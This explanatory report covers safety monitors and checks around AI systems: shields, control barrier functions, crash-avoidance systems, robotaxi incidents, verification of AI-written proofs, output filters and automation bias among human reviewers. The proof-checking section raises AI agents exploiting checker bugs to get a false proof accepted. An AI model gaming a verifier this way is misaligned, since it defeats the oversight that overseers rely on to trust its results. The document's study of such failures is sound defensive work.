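A shield removes unsafe actions from a learned controller's choices. Usage of the term varies, but *Calibrated Predictive Safety for Heterogeneous Robots* (2026) uses it for both monitors generated automatically from a specification and shields that switch to a backup whenever they cannot confirm that the system could recover from an action.

A shield has to check further ahead than the next step. To see why, suppose a cart is moving along a row of squares toward a wall at 2 squares per step, with 5 free squares ahead. At each step, its controller can raise the speed by one square per step, keep it the same or lower it by one, and the cart then moves at the new speed.

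| Action | New speed | Free squares after the move | Squares needed to stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brake | 1 | 4 | 0 |
| Keep speed | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Accelerate | 3 | 2 | 3 |

Accelerating does not cause an immediate crash, so a monitor that checked only the next step would allow it. But the cart would then need 3 squares to stop and have only 2, so a shield removes this action and lets the learned controller choose between the other two.

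To find such cases, a computer works backward. It marks every state in which the cart has hit the wall, then every state in which every available action leads to a marked state, and repeats the second step until it finds no more. The shield then blocks any action that leads to a marked state. This takes a moment for the cart, but an aircraft model with eight variables and 100 values for each has 10<sup>16</sup> states, so engineers need another method.

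### Control barrier functions

A control barrier function, *h*, measures how far a system is from the edge of its safe set. The system is safe while *h* ≥ 0, and the monitor allows only commands for which

d*h*/d*t* ≥ −α*h*

where α is a positive constant. Far from the edge, *h* may fall quickly. Near the edge it may fall only slowly, and at *h* = 0 it may not fall at all. A system that starts with *h* = *h*<sub>0</sub> therefore always has at least *h*<sub>0</sub>*e*<sup>−α*t*</sup> left after time *t*, which never reaches zero.

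Suppose a slow robot can change speed almost instantly, *h* is its distance from a wall, and α is 1 per second. The robot may approach the wall at up to 2 metres per second when it is 2 metres away, and at up to 0.5 metres per second when it is 0.5 metres away. If the learned controller commands 1.5 metres per second at 0.5 metres, the monitor reduces the command to 0.5 metres per second. Unlike Simplex, this method makes the smallest change that satisfies the condition and keeps using the learned controller.

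For a car, *h* has to include the speed, because a car cannot stop instantly. The hard part is to find an *h* for which a permitted command always exists, given the limits of the brakes and steering. Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, avoid searching all the states of an aircraft. Their software repeatedly simulates a backup manoeuvre from the aircraft's present state and takes the smallest safety margin during that manoeuvre as *h*. It then mixes the pilot's command with the backup command:

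command = (1 − λ) × pilot + λ × backup, with λ = *e*<sup>−β*h*</sup>

Here β is a positive constant. Far from the limits, λ is close to 0 and the pilot flies normally, but at the edge λ is 1 and the backup has full control. The method can be overcautious, because some other manoeuvre might have kept the aircraft safe for longer.

### A braking monitor

In this hypothetical example, a monitor makes a car brake before it hits a stationary object. The car travels at 20 metres per second (72 km/h). The brakes take 0.5 seconds to respond, then slow the car by 5 metres per second every second.

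- During the delay, the car travels 20 × 0.5 = 10 metres.
- While braking, it travels 20<sup>2</sup> / (2 × 5) = 40 metres.

The monitor must therefore act when the gap is 50 metres. In the notation above, with a gap *d* and speed *v*,

*h* = *d* − 0.5*v* − *v*<sup>2</sup>/10

and the monitor acts when *h* reaches zero.

Now suppose the distance sensor reads 15% too high. When it reports 50 metres, the real gap is 50 / 1.15, or about 43.5 metres. The monitor acts as specified, but the car hits the object at about 8 metres per second (29 km/h).

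A safety margin helps. If the monitor acts at a reading of 57.5 metres, it allows for a 15% error. If it checks only ten times a second, it needs another 2 metres because the car can travel that far between checks. On a wet road where the brakes slow the car by only 3 metres per second every second, the car needs about 77 metres in all. A monitor that allows for all of this will often brake hard unnecessarily, which annoys passengers and can surprise the driver behind. Bloomfield and Rushby add that the main controller then has to use less efficient manoeuvres, including some it has correctly assessed as unnecessary, to avoid triggering the monitor.

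*Towards Safe World Models* (2026) notes that a monitor is useful only while the system remains controllable, and cannot protect against a hazard that nobody can observe. If a person steps out 20 metres ahead of a vehicle, no margin helps, and the only protection is to have driven more slowly beforehand.

### Evidence from fighter aircraft

The best field evidence comes from a system that monitors human pilots. According to DefenceTalk, US Air Force pilots flew F-16s into the ground in 34 accidents between 1992 and 2004, killing 24 people. Many aircraft that crashed this way had nothing wrong with them. A pilot can lose consciousness in a tight turn or lose track of which way is up.

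The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, or Auto GCAS, monitors the terrain and the aircraft's path. If it predicts a crash, it rolls the aircraft level and pulls up. Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* credits it with saving 11 aircraft and 12 pilots since September 2014. Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* counts 12 aircraft and 13 pilots, and EurAsian Times' *F-22 'Disaster Averted'* counts 12 F-16s and three F-22s. The totals probably differ because the sources cover different periods and types of aircraft. Counting a save also means judging that the pilot would not have recovered in time, which is easy to believe if the pilot was unconscious. The laboratory says the system can prevent 98% of these crashes, which is a claim about its capability and not a measured success rate.

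Avoiding collisions with the ground suits a monitor unusually well because the ground is the only hazard, it does not move, and pulling up is nearly always the right response. According to Air Combat Command, the system should activate only when necessary to prevent a collision, so pilots have little reason to resent it or turn it off.

Singletary and colleagues tested their mixing method in September 2024 on a modified F-16, in 14 scenarios over five flights. In some scenarios the pilot deliberately tried to break the limits, such as by climbing through a ceiling of 22,700 feet. The backup manoeuvre was a level 180-degree turn, and the pilot kept partial control near the altitude limits. The team reported that the software passed every test, but in one test the measured g-force exceeded its limit by a fraction of a g because the aircraft takes a moment to respond to a command.

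A monitor treats a command the same way whether it came from a person or a neural network, so these results are relevant to AI. But an AI controller might need the fallback much more often than a human pilot. A fallback that fails once in 1,000 uses gives very good protection to a pilot who needs it once in a career, while a controller that needs it ten times a day would crash about every 100 days.

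### Evidence from robots with learned controllers

Recent studies have tested monitors on robots that follow instructions in ordinary language. They include *Multi-Link Safety Filtering for VLA Policies Around Moving Hazards* (Agarwal, 2026), *Verifiable Foundation Models for Robot Safety* (2026) and *CarryOn* (2026).

| Source | Test | Without monitor | With monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agarwal | Simulated arm near an object it should not touch | Disturbed the object in 65.6% of runs | 27.3% |
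| Agarwal | Physical arm, 16 runs each way | Touched the object in 11 | 3 |
| *Verifiable Foundation Models for Robot Safety* | Physical robot avoiding obstacles, 18 runs with the monitor | Collided in 27.8% | None |
| *CarryOn* | Physical robot moving a toy or real carrot past an obstacle, 20 runs each way | Finished without contact in none | 20 |

The monitors clearly helped, but the physical tests were small. A robot that collides in 15% of runs would have about a 5% chance of completing 18 runs without a collision.

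Agarwal's monitor uses a control barrier function with α = 10 and encloses the gripper, wrist and forearm in five ellipsoids. A camera system finds the object and encloses it in a sixth. The simulated test uses a strict threshold, counting any shift of the object by more than a millimetre. When Agarwal counted only runs in which the robot touched the object, the rate fell from 53.9% to 13.2%.

Imperfect perception explains some of the remaining failures. In the tests where the object moved farthest, the arm disturbed it in 46.0% of runs without the monitor, 22.4% with it, and 18.4% when the monitor received the object's exact shape and position. The monitor also does not cover the elbow and upper arm, and it only approximates how the rest of the arm will move. If no command satisfies the monitor's condition, the software has no fallback and carries out the original command. Agarwal therefore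 presents the reduction as a test result, not a guarantee.

The monitor also made the robot somewhat less useful. The physical arm finished its task in 11 of 16 runs with the monitor, compared with 13 without it. In simulated tests with a stationary object, the share of runs in which the arm avoided the object but failed to finish rose from 1.5% to 21.9%.

The robot in *Verifiable Foundation Models for Robot Safety* had a monitor with its own lidar, which measures distances with laser light. When a separate tracking system misjudged the robot's position, the robot lost its way but still avoided the obstacles. This is a good reason to give a monitor its own sensor.

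A controller trained on safe behaviour still needs a monitor. *CarryOn* reports that a model trained on 19,664 safe demonstrations still broke the safety rules in 52.6% of simulated runs. With a different model, a new monitor reduced violations to 17.2%, compared with 42.0% under an earlier monitor, but the robot completed its task without a violation in only 14.8% of runs.

### Hazards nobody wrote into the monitor

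A monitor's envelope is the set of states it permits. The envelope protects only against hazards that people accounted for when they defined it. In a lane closed for roadworks, for example, the braking monitor above would measure a clear road ahead and not intervene.

Waymo's cars repeatedly entered such lanes in 2026. Roads & Bridges' *Why Did Waymo Pull Its Robotaxis Off Highways?* reports 13 cases in federal records, six in Phoenix and seven in the San Francisco Bay Area. In Phoenix, the cars failed to recognise ramp-closure signs and drove past them. In the Bay Area, the software either failed to recognise the roadworks or prioritised avoiding other hazards. Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* reports that Waymo paused freeway rides in May, filed a recall report in June and resumed the service later in the year.

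On November 5, three Waymo cars entered an active closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame. The next day, on Interstate 280, another of its cars tried to pass highway patrol vehicles that were holding back traffic, and an officer swerved in front of it to slow it down. California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred the cars from freeways on November 11, citing "recurring incursions by its vehicles into active construction zones" (Paoletto, 2026, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*). Waymo stressed that the Route 101 incident caused no collision or injury.

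A car with a working collision monitor can keep a safe distance from everything around it and still be in a lane where a road crew expects no traffic. A rule against entering closed lanes is easy to write, but the monitor can apply it only if it can detect a closed lane from cones, signs, parked trucks or an officer's gestures. Developers started using AI because they needed this kind of perception.

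Emergency braking has similar gaps in ordinary cars. Bloomfield and Rushby cite tests by the American Automobile Association in which it worked fairly well against rear-end collisions but not at all against sideways collisions at intersections. They also cite a US study that sorted 5.9 million accidents into 37 categories. A monitor for each category might cover more accidents, but each monitor would add false alarms. The opposite argument is that the causes matter little at the last second, because the car can then only brake or swerve. This is reasonable for collisions, but braking or swerving does little to help when a car is blocking a fire engine.

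### When the fallback does harm

On October 2, 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian who was crossing against the signal, and the impact threw her in front of a driverless car operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) reconstructs what happened next, using reports that Cruise commissioned.

| Time after the Cruise car hit her | Event |
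|---|---|
| 0 seconds | The car hits the pedestrian at 18.6 mph, and its software wrongly records a side impact |
| 0.23 seconds | The left front wheel runs over her |
| 1.78 seconds | The car stops, with the pedestrian underneath |
| 1.83 seconds | It starts to pull over to the side of the road |
| 5.8 seconds | The software detects a spinning wheel and begins to stop the car |
| 8.8 seconds | The car stops for good, after dragging her about 20 feet |

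The car was carrying out its fallback. Developers call the goal of such a manoeuvre a "minimal risk condition", meaning a stable stop, usually out of the way of traffic. Koopman objects to the name because nobody guarantees that the risk is minimal. The pedestrian survived with severe injuries. The car might have dragged her up to 100 feet if the wheel had not slipped.

Cruise's investigators found no hardware or software failure. Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet* lists three errors from their report: the software lost track of the pedestrian, misjudged which part of the car had hit her, and was wrong about the car's own position. As a result, the car made a manoeuvre that is sensible after a minor side impact, but here it dragged her 20 feet. Her legs were visible in a side camera throughout, but the software did not identify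 them. Staff at a remote centre connected within five seconds, but the car was already moving.

Koopman recommends that after a collision a car should not move until it has located every nearby pedestrian, including anyone underneath it, and that it should wait briefly for a person to look. This would have prevented the car from dragging the woman. But standing still can also be dangerous. Cruise had faced public criticism for cars that stalled and blocked streets, and Koopman suspects that this influenced the design. Paoletto mentions videos of Waymo cars stuck at railway crossings, where staying put could be the worst choice. Engineers therefore have to analyse the hazards of a fallback in each situation where it may take over, as they do for the main controller.

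### When failure rates multiply

Engineers can stack several layers of protection, and it is tempting to multiply their failure rates. If the controller and the monitor each fail once in 10,000 trips, both would fail together once in 100 million. But the general formula is

P(both fail) = P(controller fails) × P(monitor fails, given that the controller has failed)

and the second factor equals the monitor's ordinary failure rate only if the failures are independent.

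Suppose that both layers fail only in fog, that one trip in 100 is foggy, and that each layer fails on one foggy trip in 100. Each then fails once in 10,000 trips overall. On a foggy trip, both fail with a chance of 1 in 10,000, even if they have nothing in common except the fog. Over all trips that comes to

1/100 × 1/100 × 1/100 = 1/1,000,000

which is 100 times as often as the simple multiplication suggests.

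A backup loses most of its benefit if it runs the same software as the main system. Ariane 5's backup unit stopped for the same reason as the main one. Using different teams, sensors and training data helps, but Bloomfield and Rushby see no feasible way to confirm that two systems are fully independent. Testers would need about 300 million failure-free trips to show a combined failure rate below one in 100 million. If they could run that many, they would not need to estimate the combined rate by multiplying the systems' separate failure rates. Very different systems can also fail together because some situations are inherently hard. For example, two cameras from different makers would both have difficulty recognising a person who has just been thrown under a car.

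Bloomfield and Rushby still recommend several layers, modelled on nuclear power stations, where one system runs the plant, a second intervenes to keep it within limits, and a third shuts it down. The safety argument relies on the third system. The claim for the second is more modest, that it makes shutdowns rarer, and needs much weaker evidence.

### Whether a guarded AI needs assurance of its own

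Winther and Fredriksen argue that engineers spend too much effort on making AI itself safe. If a conventional safety function protects the equipment, the AI's mistakes merely trigger that function more often, which is a reliability problem. In their example, a car could avoid collisions using radar or lidar and simple rules, and keep to its lane by following a cable buried in the road, so that AI would only make the ride smoother.

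But most roads have no such cable, and simple rules cannot identify a closed lane. Winther and Fredriksen concede that AI may be the only realistic option for autonomous driving. Bloomfield and Rushby also want to put as little trust in AI as possible, but they ask how the monitor in each design gets its information about the world.

| Design | Can engineers assure the whole system? |
|---|---|
| AI perceives and acts, with no monitor | No |
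| A conventional monitor with its own simple sensing | Yes, if a crude picture of the world is enough |
| A conventional monitor that uses the AI's picture | No, because an object missing from the picture is missing for both |
| Both of these monitors | Yes, on the same condition, and with fewer emergency stops |
| A monitor with a second AI system for perception | No |
| Two different AI systems that build one shared picture | Only weakly |

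The crash of an Uber test car in Arizona in March 2018 illustrates the third row. The car's sensors detected a woman walking a bicycle 5.6 seconds before it hit and killed her. The software classified her in turn as a vehicle, "other", a bicycle and unknown, and never correctly predicted her path. A monitor that relied on the same predicted path could not have helped. One that treated every solid object as an obstacle might have, because it would not have needed to classify her, but it would also brake hard for harmless objects such as an empty cardboard box.

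The argument for guarding AI instead of assuring it is strong where simple instruments can detect every serious hazard. Bloomfield and Rushby give the example of an uncrewed aircraft that is safe as long as it stays inside a certain block of airspace, which ordinary navigation equipment can check. Engineers can sometimes change the job so that simple instruments are enough, for instance by giving a driverless shuttle bus its own track. Where the monitor itself needs AI to recognise the hazard, as it does when detecting closed lanes or filtering a chatbot's text, engineers still need evidence that this AI is accurate enough.

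The level crossing lies between these cases. Engineers could add a radar and allow a green signal only if the radar and the camera network both report a clear track. The radar does not have to identify objects, and it would probably detect the snow-covered car that the network missed. But it has to be sensitive enough to detect a cyclist lying on the track. If that makes it react to windblown bags too, the signal will stay red for long periods, and some people will walk round the barrier.

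## Checking each generated answer before it is used

The radar at the level crossing can override the camera because it measures the track directly. No instrument measures whether a proof, a program or a piece of medical advice is right, so a person or another program has to examine the answer. A computer can check some answers almost perfectly, but for many others the only check is a filter that lets some harmful answers through, or a person who may simply agree with the AI.

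### Answers that are hard to find but easy to check

Suppose an AI system has to load a rescue boat with as many crates as possible. A crate of food weighs 2 units and takes up 1 unit of space, while a crate of medicine weighs 1 unit and takes up 2 units of space. The boat can carry 8 units of weight and has 7 units of space. The system recommends 3 crates of food and 2 of medicine.

Anyone can confirm that this load fits, because it weighs 2 × 3 + 2 = 8 and takes up 3 + 2 × 2 = 7. It is less obvious that no other load has more crates. The system can prove this with a certificate, which is extra information that makes an answer easy to check. Here the certificate is the instruction "add the two limits". For *x* crates of food and *y* of medicine, this gives

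(2*x* + *y*) + (*x* + 2*y*) ≤ 8 + 7

so 3(*x* + *y*) ≤ 15, and the boat can never hold more than five crates.

A very short program can make both checks. Engineers have to vet that program and the limits it uses, but not the system that found the load. When they approve the check, they in effect approve every load that can pass it, including loads nobody thought of. A bad AI system cannot get an overweight load accepted, but it may often fail to find a load that passes, so the crew needs a fallback.

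However, the limits can be wrong. If a crate of medicine really weighs 3 units, the certificate is still valid, but the boat carries 12 units instead of 8.

Certificates can also be long. To show that a problem has no solution, a solver may have to list millions of steps, and the checker has to go through every one. Mathematical proofs are certificates too, and some are now too long for anyone to read.

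### The Riemann proof

In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. He found the proof with Claude. According to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026), he guided the search and credits Claude with a crucial suggestion late in the argument. The proof had 17 million lines and no accompanying paper to explain it. A mathematician who read 1,000 lines an hour would need 17,000 hours, or more than eight working years, to read it all.

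The proof is in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. Every Lean proof has to pass the kernel, a small program that people trust to reject invalid steps (Breitner, 2026, *Riemann con leche*). The kernel checks a proof the same way whether a person or an AI system wrote it.

Lean's community certified the proof the next day. The Lean community blog's *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) gives four reasons:

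1. The statement is right. Experts had already vetted the definition of the Riemann hypothesis in Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics. It says that if ζ(*s*) = 0, and *s* is neither 1 nor one of the numbers −2, −4, −6 and so on, then the real part of *s* is 1/2.
2. The code compiles. Dozens of people compiled it without errors and got the same exported proof.
3. The code proves that statement and not a similar one. Two independent tools compared them.
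4. The proof is valid. Several checkers in different programming languages accepted the exported copy, which contains no running code that could interfere with them.

Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, recorded that one checker, nanoda, took just under 28 minutes on 80 processor threads, and another, con-leche, took little more than three minutes on 64. Older versions of two checkers did not support one kind of definition in the proof, so they gave no verdict, as a checker should when it cannot handle something. Sutherland ran the checks with Claude Code, a product of the company whose AI had helped find the proof, but anyone with a large enough computer can download the files and repeat the checks.

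The checker can have faults too. In July 2026 a bug came to light that allowed malicious code to make the Lean kernel accept a proof of a false statement. Another checker, nanoda, did not have this bug, according to the release notes of Lean (2026), but it had a different one, so a single false proof could have exploited both bugs. Using several checkers gives less protection against someone looking for weaknesses in all of them than against independent faults.

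Some people had worried that an AI agent might find it easier to exploit a bug in a proof checker than to write a real proof. Breitner responded with con-leche, a checker that is mathematically proven never to accept a false proof, assuming that ordinary set theory is consistent. Breitner has not yet seen an agent try to exploit such a bug unless somebody asked it to.

### Software that comes with a proof

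Developers can use the same method for programs. They state what a program must do, an AI system writes the program and a proof that the program does this, and a checker accepts or rejects the proof. If the AI system cannot find a proof, the developers lose time, but no unproved code goes into use.

*A benchmark for vericoding* (September 2025) found that language models succeeded at 82.2% of such tasks in Dafny, a language designed for proofs, but at only 26.8% in Lean. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) reported that the best model's score on an easier task, restoring missing hints that a verifier needs, had risen from about 68% to 89%.

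By autumn 2026, AI systems were writing proofs about software in everyday use. In *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026), Anthropic and its partner Theorem describe how Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries and found bugs that had gone unnoticed for years. Smith reports in *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (2026) that the proofs run to 180 million lines.

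Kaashoek and Zeldovich (2026) describe one such project in detail in *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level*. They used AI agents to help write 1.6 million lines of proof about xv6, a small operating system with 6,657 lines of human-written code. The work took 102 days and uncovered 11 bugs. People still did a lot of the work. The two researchers planned the proof, helped design its intermediate specifications, and gave the agents instructions that were about three times as long as the paper.

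One of their theorems limits what can appear on the screen. If a user types "echo hello world", the system can print only "hello world" or one of the listed errors. A system that printed nothing would also satisfy this theorem, so the researchers point out that anyone can run xv6 and see that it responds. They did not prove that one program cannot read another's data.

In lean-zip, AI agents wrote both the program and the proofs. It compresses files, and one of its main theorems is

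decompress(compress(*data*)) = *data*

for any data smaller than 1 gigabyte. kirancodes.me's *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes an attempt to break it. The tester removed the theorems and documentation, so that a Claude agent would not give up early, and had the agent attack the program over a weekend. In more than 105 million trials, the agent found no memory faults in the program's own code. It did find that a file claiming an impossible size could crash the part that reads archives, which had no theorems at all. It also found a fault in the software that every Lean program runs on, which all the proofs assume to be correct.

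### How a wrong specification lets bad code pass

On its own, the lean-zip theorem would also be true of a program that left every file unchanged and saved no space. A checker compares code only with its specification, so it cannot detect a missing requirement.

Suppose an AI system writes a new signal program for a level crossing and proves that the signal is never green while the barrier is up. The program shows green whenever a train is approaching and the barrier is down, even if a car is trapped between the barriers, so someone could be killed. The proof is valid and the checker accepts it, because nobody wrote down the requirement that the crossing be clear of obstacles.

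Mathematicians have the same problem. Xena's blog post *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) gives as an example a wrong version of Fermat's Last Theorem, in which *aⁿ* + *bⁿ* never equals *cⁿ* for whole numbers when *n* is 3 or more. This looks right, but in Lean the whole numbers include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. The mistake would do little harm because Lean would reject any proof of a false statement. A statement that is true but weaker than intended is more dangerous because it can have a valid proof.

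OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers in October 2026. About 290 of the results came with Lean code, and in around 38 of these the code did not state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI had never said that it did, but a reader who knew only that a computer had checked the code could easily have assumed so.

Checking a theorem's formal statement can take a lot of work. The Riemann hypothesis can be stated in one line because Mathlib already defines the terms. But for a recent AI-written proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a reviewer would have to check about 5,600 lines of definitions, though this is far fewer than the 250,000 lines of code that the statement's file draws on. Xena's author had not met anyone who claimed to have checked the hardest part of those definitions.

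Developers can also ask a language model to write the specification, but the model may copy the program's mistakes into it. *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?* (2026) tested this with programs that were known to be wrong. In one part of the test, a small model, GPT-5.4-mini, wrote 29 specifications that a wrong program could pass. Twelve were too weak, and the other 17 were wrong because of the program's error. More often, the wrong program failed verification, as it should. Developers can avoid some of these faulty specifications by having the specification written from the requirements before any code exists.

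Checking each answer does not remove every error. In *Verus-SpecGym* (2026), models turned programming problems written in ordinary language into specifications, and some of these specifications accepted wrong outputs, such as two numbers with a common factor when the problem required two with no common factor. A person who tried a few examples by hand might well have noticed the mistake.

### Filters and model judges

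Most written advice has no specification that a proof checker could check it against. Chatbot operators therefore rely on programs that estimate whether an answer is acceptable.

| Check | What it reads | What it returns |
|---|---|---|
| Rule-based filter | The text of the answer | Whether the text matches a list of banned words or patterns |
| Classifier | The question, the answer or both | A score, which the operator compares with a threshold |
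| Model judge | The question, the answer and written instructions | A verdict, often with reasons |

Rule-based filters are fast and easy to audit, but they miss anything their rules don't cover, as forkast.news notes. A list of banned words would probably have let through Tessa's advice to lose one to two pounds a week, because each word is harmless on its own. A model judge might have stopped the advice if its instructions had included NEDA's policy on dieting advice and described the website's users.

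Suppose that one answer in 1,000 is harmful, and that a filter blocks 95% of harmful answers and 1% of good ones. Of a million answers, 1,000 are harmful, and the filter blocks 950 of them and lets 50 through. It also blocks 9,990 of the 999,000 good answers. Users now receive about one harmful answer in 20,000 instead of one in 1,000, but fewer than one in eleven of the blocked answers is harmful.

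The result depends heavily on how common harmful answers are. The table uses the same filter and a million answers each time.

| Harmful answers before filtering | Harmful answers that pass | Good answers blocked | Share of blocked answers that are harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 500 | 9,900 | 49% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 50 | 9,990 | 9% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0 or 1 | 10,000 | 0.1% |

A better chatbot therefore makes the same filter look worse. In the last row, the filter blocks about 1,000 good answers for each harmful one, so the operator may be tempted to raise the threshold or turn the filter off.

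The 95% is an estimate. If testers give the filter 100 harmful answers and it catches 95, its true catch rate could plausibly be from 89% to 98%. In the example, between about 20 and 110 harmful answers would get through. The estimate also assumes that the test answers resemble those the chatbot will give in use. Woebot's line about drinking, for example, had passed its automatic checks.

A model judge is easiest to assess where a mechanical check can expose its mistakes. In *Certified Program Synthesis with a Multi-Modal Verifier* (2026), a language model judged specifications written by another AI step. Seven wrong specifications, or 3.7% of the total, got past the judge, and tests with random inputs then caught two of them. The judge's miss rate can't be calculated from these figures alone, because it also depends on how many wrong specifications the judge stopped. *AfterVibe* (2026) cites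 a similar result from *Verus-SpecGym*, where running the specifications on examples exposed errors that a model judge had missed. Operators who can test an answer by running it should do so, even if a model has already approved it.

Advice on eating disorders can't be checked by running it, so the operator needs another way to find the judge's mistakes. If one answer in 20,000 is harmful, a random sample of 1,000 answers that users received would have only about a 5% chance of including a harmful one. Staff would find more harmful answers by reading those that scored just below the threshold or that users complained about.

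### When a person has the last word

Many operators have a person approve the AI's answer before anyone acts on it. This works only if the person would notice a wrong answer. People tend to accept automated recommendations and disregard information that contradicts them, which psychologists call automation bias. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* explains that people may follow bad advice, or fail to act because the system did not prompt them.

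*Augmentation or erosion?* describes a 2023 experiment by Dratsch and colleagues that provides the clearest measurements. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms on a standard scale. Each came with a suggested rating that the radiologists believed was from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong.

| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
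|---|---|---|
| Little | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Great | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Even the most experienced group was far worse at catching wrong suggestions than the 95% filter in the example above. These percentages would not apply directly to a hospital, because the AI was simulated and a product that was wrong 12 times in 40 would probably not stay in use for long. If errors were rarer, radiologists might watch for them even less. The gap is also between results with right suggestions and results with wrong ones, so part of it could come from the right suggestions helping.

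*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports another experiment, a simulation with 223 health professionals, in which incorrect AI recommendations pushed accuracy below the baseline. Correct recommendations made a right decision ten times as likely, though this figure must refer to the odds unless the professionals were very often wrong without help. People also deferred to the AI more when its answer was harder to check.

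*The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* cites a randomised trial in which physicians showed significant automation bias when a leading language model gave them wrong advice. Fluent, confident wording might make the bias stronger than it was with older systems, but *Augmentation or erosion?* found no study that tested this directly.

Asking the AI to explain its answers does not consistently reduce automation bias, and the explanations sometimes increase people's trust in a wrong recommendation. Nicholls had the same worry about expert systems in 1990.

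#### Too little time

If a chatbot gives a million answers a day and a reviewer takes one minute to check each, the operator needs more than 2,000 reviewers working eight-hour shifts. Reviewing only the 10,940 answers that the filter blocked would take about 23 reviewers.

Those 23 people could let more harmful answers reach users. More than 90% of the answers they see are good, so they soon learn that approving an answer is usually right. If they wrongly release one in ten of the 950 harmful answers, another 95 reach users, raising the total to 145. The total would be 50 if the operator discarded everything the filter blocked, but users would then lose all 9,990 of the good answers it blocked, most of which the reviewers would release.

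In a car there may be no time for review, as in the Cruise crash. A doctor talking to a patient has some time, but not much. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* tested an AI aid that made suggestions during the conversation, while physicians were still gathering information and forming their own ideas. It found signs of overreliance, and argues that the value of such an aid may depend on both the quality of the model and how the aid fits into the physician's reasoning.

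#### Reviewers who know less than the system

A reviewer can also be wrong to disagree. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial in which 50 physicians had an hour to work through up to six written cases. Those who could use a language model scored 76% for diagnostic reasoning, and those with only conventional resources scored 74%, a difference that could be due to chance. The model alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the physicians without it, yet those who could use it gained little from its help.

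This result comes from one model on a small set of written cases, and current models are stronger. Still, it is hard to argue from it that a physician's approval always adds safety. Physicians who always agree with the model add nothing, and those who overrule it at random will mostly replace good answers with worse ones. To be useful, physicians have to disagree mainly when the model is wrong, and the mammogram experiment suggests that this is difficult even for specialists.

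One remedy is to have reviewers record their own answer before they see the AI's. The AI then cannot influence that first answer, and reviewers can look more closely where the two disagree. But this saves no work, and it is useless if the reviewers could not have produced an answer themselves. Operators can also insert known errors into the work and count how many the reviewers catch, so that they at least measure how well human oversight works instead of assuming that it does.

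Another approach is to divide the checking between people and computers, as was done for the Riemann proof. No reviewer could have read its 17 million lines, so people vetted the one-line statement and the definitions behind it, and computers checked the rest. Similarly, a pharmacist could approve a table of maximum doses and let a program compare every generated prescription with it. The program would catch a tenfold overdose at any hour, but it would miss the wrong drug prescribed at a safe dose.

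### Building a system around the AI

The term "guardrails", which developers often use for filters and similar checks, is misleading. A guardrail on a road stands in the way of every car that leaves the road at that point, whereas the filter in the example lets through one in twenty harmful answers. A filter may also need information about who is asking and why, while a guardrail works regardless of where the driver wanted to go.

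In *Managing the risks of genAI through a safety-critical lens* (Alexander, 2026), Rob Alexander of the University of York's Centre for Assuring Autonomy recommends building a system around the AI tool, broader than a filter, to compensate for its mistakes. Its developers should foresee likely failures, assess how much harm each could do, take steps to prevent them, and detect or limit those that still happen. They should then monitor the system in use to check whether these measures work, and be ready to stop using it. Alexander warns that the work may be closer to developing custom software than to using a vendor's product, and that something that seemed to work in a prototype may prove too unsafe to use. He would ask for much less where a bad answer is harmless and easy to spot, as with an illustration for a presentation.

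A chatbot like Tessa could send approved replies to common questions and generate answers only for the rest. A model given NEDA's policy could check the generated answers, every answer could include a helpline number, and staff could follow up on complaints. None of these safeguards is reliable alone, and several would miss the same subtly bad sentence.

Bloomfield and Rushby accept that a guard may use AI, provided that simpler guards monitor it, ending with one that engineers can assure by conventional means. They add that this protection depends on well-defined requirements, because without them no guard can detect an error. An automated dispenser's final guard can be a pump that physically cannot exceed a certain rate, whereas a chatbot's is usually another AI model or a person.

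Even an expert with plenty of time cannot properly vet some answers. Alexander gives the example of using generative AI to analyse the hazards of a new machine. Engineers can read the AI's list of hazards and strike out mistakes, but much of the value of a hazard analysis is in what they learn about the machine while doing it. A list that looks complete can still leave them without that understanding, and nobody can tell from the list alone whether they have it.

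## What standards and regulators ask for

Before a level crossing with a camera network can open, assessors must decide that its protections are good enough, usually by judging them against published standards. Most of these standards assume that developers can write down everything the software must do. Standards committees are now working out what to require when developers can't.

### IEC 61508

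IEC 61508, from the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), is the general standard for electronic safety systems, and ISO 26262 adapts it for cars. IEC 61508 deals with safety functions, each of which protects against a particular hazardous event. At the crossing, one safety function keeps the signal red while something is on the track. Engineers give each function a safety integrity level (SIL), which limits how often it may fail dangerously. The limits for functions that work continuously are as follows.

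| Level | Dangerous failures per hour must stay below | Roughly one failure in |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 10<sup>−5</sup> | 11 years |
| SIL 2 | 10<sup>−6</sup> | 110 years |
| SIL 3 | 10<sup>−7</sup> | 1,100 years |
| SIL 4 | 10<sup>−8</sup> | 11,000 years |

Higher levels also call for stricter development methods. According to *Functional Safety and Artificial Intelligence*, a blog post by the chipmaker Analog Devices, the 2010 edition does not recommend AI above SIL 1 and is neutral about it at SIL 1.

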